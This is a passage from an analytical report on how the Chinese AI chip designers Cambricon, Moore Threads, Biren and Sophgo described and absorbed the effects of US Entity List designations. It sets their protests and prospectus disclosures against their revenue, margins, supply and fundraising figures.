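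In other respects Cambricon became more candid. In its 2024 annual report, it no longer called the effect limited or ruled out major harm to product development. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that it had worked under restrictions and attacks. In its 2025 prospectus, it restored a weaker version of the point about scarce suppliers that it had deleted in February 2023. By then it had good results to report alongside the warning, so candour was less risky.

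### Why revenue grew anyway

Cambricon's revenue rose 66% in 2024 to 1.17 billion yuan. In 2025 it reached 6.50 billion, and the company made its first annual profit.

Cambricon's growth started abruptly in the last quarter of 2024, when it took in 989 million yuan in revenue. Figures in the 2025 prospectus imply revenue of about 1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The company reported a profit of 272 million yuan for the last quarter of 2024, but it would have lost 2.5 million without subsidies, recovered debts and other one-off items.

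Cambricon attributes the growth to demand for AI and to the strength of its own products. Demand clearly mattered, but it had been strong since early 2023, when Chinese companies began racing to build large language models. Investors reacted at once, and Cambricon's share price nearly tripled in the first eight months of that year, while its sales fell.

US limits on Nvidia better explain why the demand went to a Chinese supplier. In its 2022 prospectus, Cambricon put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chips at more than 90%, so even a small shift away from Nvidia would mean a lot of business for a company of Cambricon's size. Washington barred Nvidia's best AI chips from China in October 2022 and, a year later, the slower versions Nvidia had made for Chinese customers. That left those customers with the much weaker H20, and in April 2025 Washington required a licence for that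 chip too.

Cambricon's sales, however, took off about a year after the October 2023 restrictions and before the H20 restriction, which can explain only the later growth. The company probably could not supply many chips until then. It started 2024 with only 99 million yuan of inventory, and the goods it sold that year had cost 508 million, so it must have bought or made most of them during the year. Its operations used 1.18 billion yuan of cash in the third quarter, which fits heavy buying, and revenue surged in the fourth. By the end of the year inventory had risen to 1.77 billion, mainly because of materials that outside manufacturers were still processing.

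Most plausibly, the AI boom and the limits on Nvidia created customers for Cambricon from 2023, but it could serve them on a large scale only after rebuilding its supply. If so, the Entity List seriously damaged Cambricon for nearly two years, while other US rules held back its strongest competitor.

State policy helped Cambricon. Government grants reduced its 2024 loss by 217 million yuan, and its 2025 prospectus cites ten official policies that favour the industry, including a 2024 Communist Party decision to build supply chains under Chinese control. City computing centres had sustained the company through its lean years, when clusters brought in most of its revenue. But Cambricon reported no cluster revenue for 2024, so the boom did not come from that business.

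A single unnamed customer, which Cambricon calls a long-term partner, accounted for 79% of the company's sales in 2024. Cambricon says this customer bought more because the chips had become more competitive and had won its approval over years of working together. A large repeat order is evidence that the chips work, but not that the customer would have chosen them over an unrestricted Nvidia chip. Cambricon admitted in its February 2023 answer that its products were still far behind Nvidia's best in speed and energy efficiency.

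Cambricon's gross margin also fell, from 69% in 2023 to 57% in 2024 and 56% in early 2025. Lower prices for a very large customer or a more expensive way of making the chips could explain the drop. The company lists selling prices and production costs among the possible causes but does not separate their effects.

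## Moore Threads, Biren and Sophgo: private companies listed in 2023 and 2025

Moore Threads, Biren and Sophgo were private companies when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put them on the Entity List, so no stock exchange could require them to disclose the damage. Moore Threads and Biren responded in open letters. Two years later, each published a prospectus that readers could check its letter against.

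Moore Threads and Biren both design graphics processors (GPUs), chips first built to draw images and now also used to train and run AI models. Zhang Jianzhong, formerly Nvidia's general manager in China, founded Moore Threads in 2020 and runs it. Zhang Wen, a Harvard-trained lawyer who had worked on Wall Street, founded Biren in 2019 and is its chief executive.

### The protests of October 2023

Biren and Moore Threads both responded almost at once. Gao, writing for the trade news service JW Insights, reported that Biren "strongly opposes" the decision, would appeal and was still assessing the effects. The Korea Times' *US sanctions on Biren and Moore Threads strike strong blow* reported that Biren also called on Washington to "re-examine" the designation. The reports attribute these statements to the company, not to Zhang Wen personally. Moore Threads published a "strong protest" and pointed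 to its internal system for complying with export controls.

Each company insisted that it obeyed the law wherever it operated, but BIS had listed them for developing advanced chips, not for breaking a rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October listings all targeted these two companies. Three of the 13 listed entities have neither Biren nor Moore Threads in their main names, but Moore Threads later disclosed that it owns stakes in two of them, Light Cloud and Superburning Semiconductor, and Biren identified the third, Suzhou Xinyan, as part of its group.

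It is unclear whether Biren ever filed its appeal. In *全球發售* (2025), the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale, Biren wrote that it knew of no lawsuit, arbitration or other legal action connected with the designation. That makes a court challenge very unlikely, but Biren might not count a written request to the committee that runs the Entity List as legal action. Any such request had not succeeded by December 2025, when Biren reported that eight of its companies were still on the list.

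Biren reports one change to its Entity List entry. The company had changed its name in September 2023, less than six weeks before BIS listed it under the old name. In April 2024 BIS added the new name, which removed any doubt that the entry covered the renamed company.

### Zhang Jianzhong's letter to staff

On 6 November 2023, Zhang Jianzhong wrote to Moore Threads' employees that there was "no darkest moment for Chinese GPUs", only a bright future (Li, 2023, JW Insights). He also announced job cuts in the letter, calling them tough but necessary. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the plan, reported that the company would cut a single-digit percentage of its roughly 1,000 employees.

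Zhang also announced two new divisions, for AI and "metaverse" computing (the processing behind shared virtual worlds), and a three-year plan to speed up the company's own research and improve its products. TechNode reported that he blamed the job cuts directly on US sanctions, writing that the new American rules had "severely harmed" China's GPU and AI chip industry.

Moore Threads had other reasons to save money. *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the prospectus for its listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, reports that the company lost 1.89 billion yuan in 2022 on revenue of 46 million, and another 1.70 billion in 2023. Judging by its inventory figures, it ended 2023 with total assets of only about 2.0 billion yuan. It could not have continued for long without new investors, whether or not it was on the Entity List.

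Its retail prices also suggest it was short of buyers or cash. In the week of the letter, its main gaming card was on sale for 1,199 yuan, down from 2,999. The annual Singles' Day sales explain some of that discount, but a company worried mainly about running out of chips would have had little reason to cut its price so far.

Zhang had promised that nothing would shake the company's determination to build China's best all-purpose GPU. Its research spending was consistent with that promise, rising from 1.12 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.33 billion in 2023 and 1.36 billion in 2024, while Cambricon's was falling. The metaverse is less prominent now. In the letter to investors that opens the prospectus, Moore Threads lists its markets as AI computing, cloud computing and personal computing.

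### What Moore Threads told investors

Moore Threads began preparing for a listing in November 2024, according to TechNode's *Chinese GPU unicorn Moore Threads files for IPO in China* (2024). The exchange's listing committee approved it in September 2025, less than three months after receiving the application, Caixin reported in *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025).

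Moore Threads' investor letter has a signature line for Zhang Jianzhong as chairman and "actual controller", the Chinese legal term for whoever controls a company in practice. The company has no controlling shareholder. In the letter, Moore Threads concedes that it still trails Nvidia in research strength, accumulated technology and its base of customers and software. The letter doesn't mention the Entity List, which appears a few pages later as the third of eight main risks.

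Moore Threads told investors that the designation placed "certain" limits on buying American materials and on buying or using circuit designs and development tools that contain American technology. It said it had adjusted its supply chain, but that new suppliers might cost more. It also said that, in an extreme case, its revenue could fall sharply if the United States or other countries imposed further restrictions.

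This warning is milder than "severely harmed", although a prospectus usually contains the more alarming language. By then the company had had two years to adapt, and Zhang had written the letter to justify dismissals. The warning covers materials, designs and tools but leaves out the most serious consequence of footnote 4, the loss of foreign foundries.

Moore Threads' balance sheet gives a better idea of the pressure on supply. Its advance payments to suppliers rose from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 567 million a year later and 1.13 billion by June 2025, well above its revenue for that half-year. The company attributes the rise to its growth and to unspecified changes in its "internal and external environment", which required it to order early and pay deposits. A fifteenfold rise in 18 months suggests that suppliers had more bargaining power than Moore Threads, although any chip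 designer growing this quickly would pay more in advance.

Customers did not desert Moore Threads, as one Chinese analyst had predicted when BIS acted. Revenue reached 438 million yuan in 2024 and 702 million in the first half of 2025. But it was very uneven, and in the third quarter of 2025 the company took in 83 million and lost 453 million, more than it had lost in the previous six months. It forecast revenue of 1.22 to 1.50 billion for the full year and a net loss of 730 million to 1.17 billion.

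Management expects a profit in 2027 at the earliest, assuming revenue of 5.98 billion yuan, nearly 14 times the 2024 figure, and a gross margin of 61%. The forecast also includes 307 million yuan of income from government grants, without which the company would make only a slight profit.

Moore Threads still raised 8.0 billion yuan by selling 70 million shares at 114.28 yuan each. A national insurance investment fund bought 500 million yuan of the shares, and Zhang put about 30 million yuan into a plan for managers and key staff. The price reached 941 yuan within five trading days, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. On 11 December 2025 the company warned that the shares had risen too fast and might fall steeply, and that its new AI chip had not yet earned any revenue.

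### How Biren lost TSMC

Biren's manufacturing trouble began a year before its designation. In August 2022 it unveiled the BR100, a 7-nanometre GPU that it said could reach three times the peak performance of comparable products. Two months later Washington restricted foreign manufacturers from making chips above certain performance limits for China. TSMC suspended its services to Biren to comply, according to an October 2022 Bloomberg report cited by The Korea Times.

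The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO* instead says the 2023 designation stopped Biren from using TSMC. The two accounts are compatible, because under the 2022 limits Biren could still hope to have a slower design made in Taiwan, until footnote 4 ruled that out. It is unclear whether TSMC made anything for Biren in the year between.

Biren seems to have dropped the BR100, the chip that had made its name. In its prospectus summary, the company wrote that it had successfully developed two chips, the BR106 and the BR110, and had made a stronger product, the BR166, by packaging two BR106 processors together. It did not list the BR100. Losing TSMC is the obvious explanation, though a design can also fail for technical or commercial reasons.

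Biren now says its suppliers are mainly Chinese contract manufacturers and materials providers, and its definition of China excludes Taiwan. Like Hygon and Cambricon, it does not name its foundry there. If its current chips need a 7-nanometre process, as the BR100 did, SMIC is again the most likely maker.

### "No material adverse effect"

In October 2023 Biren said only that it was assessing the impact of its designation. Two years later it told Hong Kong investors that the designation had not materially harmed the development or sale of its products, and that it did not expect material harm in the future.

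Biren wrote that its companies on the Entity List had stopped buying some items from former suppliers, including some that its GPUs require. It said it had since switched to Chinese suppliers or developed replacements itself, without any serious loss of performance, and expected to benefit in the long run from lower costs and better local support. It also said that no investor had withdrawn and no existing customer had left because of the designation.

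Biren was less confident when listing its risk factors. It said it could not guarantee that it would find technology of the same quality at a similar cost, and that its operations might suffer materially if Chinese suppliers failed to deliver enough.

Some of its figures also fit poorly with the reassurance. In 2023, Biren recorded a loss of 108.7 million yuan on "certain assets", more than its revenue of 62 million yuan that year. It recorded no such loss in the other periods it reported. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* links the loss to the Entity List but mistakes it for the company's total loss for the year, which was 1.74 billion yuan. The link is plausible, since a chip designer that loses its foundry may have to write off materials and equipment, but the summary of Biren's accounts gives no cause.

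New investment almost stopped as well. Biren raised 4.7 billion yuan in its first 18 months, but only 280 million in 2022, 50 million in 2023 and nothing in 2024. This is consistent with its statement that no investor had withdrawn, since investors can keep their shares without buying more. The designation cannot explain all of the decline, which began before October 2023.

Investors returned in 2025, putting in 2.4 billion yuan in the first half and another 1.9 billion in July and August. Sources told Reuters that a round of about 1.5 billion yuan was led mainly by state-linked investors (*China AI chip firm Biren raises new funds, plans Hong Kong IPO*, 2025).

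Its purchases recovered at about the same time. They fell from about 640 million yuan in 2022 to roughly 510 million in each of 2023 and 2024, then rose to about 880 million in the first half of 2025 alone. This is some of the best evidence that the new supply chain works, although it depends more on a single company than the old one did, with the largest supplier's share up from 20% to 35%.

| Million yuan | 2022 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
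|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads: revenue | 46 | 438 | 702 |
| Moore Threads: research spending | 1,116 | 1,359 | 557 |
| Moore Threads: net loss | 1,894 | 1,618 | 271 |
| Biren: revenue | 0.5 | 337 | 59 |
| Biren: research spending | 1,018 | 827 | 572 |
| Biren: adjusted net loss | 1,038 | 767 | 552 |

Biren's adjusted loss excludes share awards, listing costs and a large accounting charge for investors' right to sell their shares back to the company. That right ended with the listing.

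Biren has yet to show the lower costs it expects from Chinese suppliers. Its gross margin fell from 76% in 2023 to 53% in 2024 and 32% in the first half of 2025. The company attributes the decline to its product mix, especially higher sales of an entry-level model. That may well be right, because Biren has so few customers that a single order can change its average margin.

### Does Biren still use American technology?

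Biren also wrote that it does not currently buy or use items under US export controls. If it meant everything subject to the US export rules, then it designs its chips without any American EDA software, which would be remarkable. It may have meant only the products on the Commerce Department's control list, which is a narrower group.

Biren's American lawyers, Jacobson Burton Kelley, concluded that the company complies with US export law, including when it orders chips from a foundry. The banks sponsoring the share sale said they had found no reason to object. The lawyers' conclusion is hard to reconcile with the wording of footnote 4, which also covers foundries inside China. It may rest on facts about the foundry or on a narrower reading of the rule, and BIS need not agree with it.

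Biren wrote that its group companies that are not on the Entity List do not buy items subject to the US export rules and have no plans to, which rules out using them as a workaround. It therefore did not expect much harm even if BIS revived the subsidiaries rule it suspended in November 2025.

Since January 2025, separate US investment rules have barred Americans, with some exceptions, from investing in Entity List companies that design advanced chips. Biren warned that it probably falls under this ban, so Americans could not buy shares in its Hong Kong offering. They could buy them later on the exchange, provided they gained no special say in running the company. Before the rules took effect, JPMorgan Chase Bank and Morgan Stanley were among the buyers when Cambricon sold shares in 2023.

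Biren still raised $717 million, at the top of its price range, according to BTW Media's *China's Biren raises $717M in Hong Kong AI chip IPO*. It had warned that its net loss for 2025 would grow considerably, partly because of spending on its next chip, the BR20X. The Next Web's *China's Biren raises $892M to build GPUs that can take on Nvidia* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Biren was selling another HK$7 billion of shares, about $892 million, to increase production.

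### Sophgo's denial

Sophgo faced questions about its ties to Huawei before it was added to the Entity List. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. Reuters reported that the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, and that TSMC had stopped supplying the company. Sophgo replied on its website that it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it.

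Sophgo's denial was much more specific than the protests from Biren and Moore Threads, and so easier to prove false. But outsiders have not seen the report, so they cannot judge it. The denial also does not explain how a chip matching Sophgo's order got into a Huawei product.

BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025, citing a risk that chips would be diverted to Huawei. BIS can establish such a risk without proving that Sophgo knowingly supplied Huawei, so Sophgo could meet the test for designation even if its account of its own dealings is true. It is unclear how Sophgo responded to the designation itself or how its business has done since.
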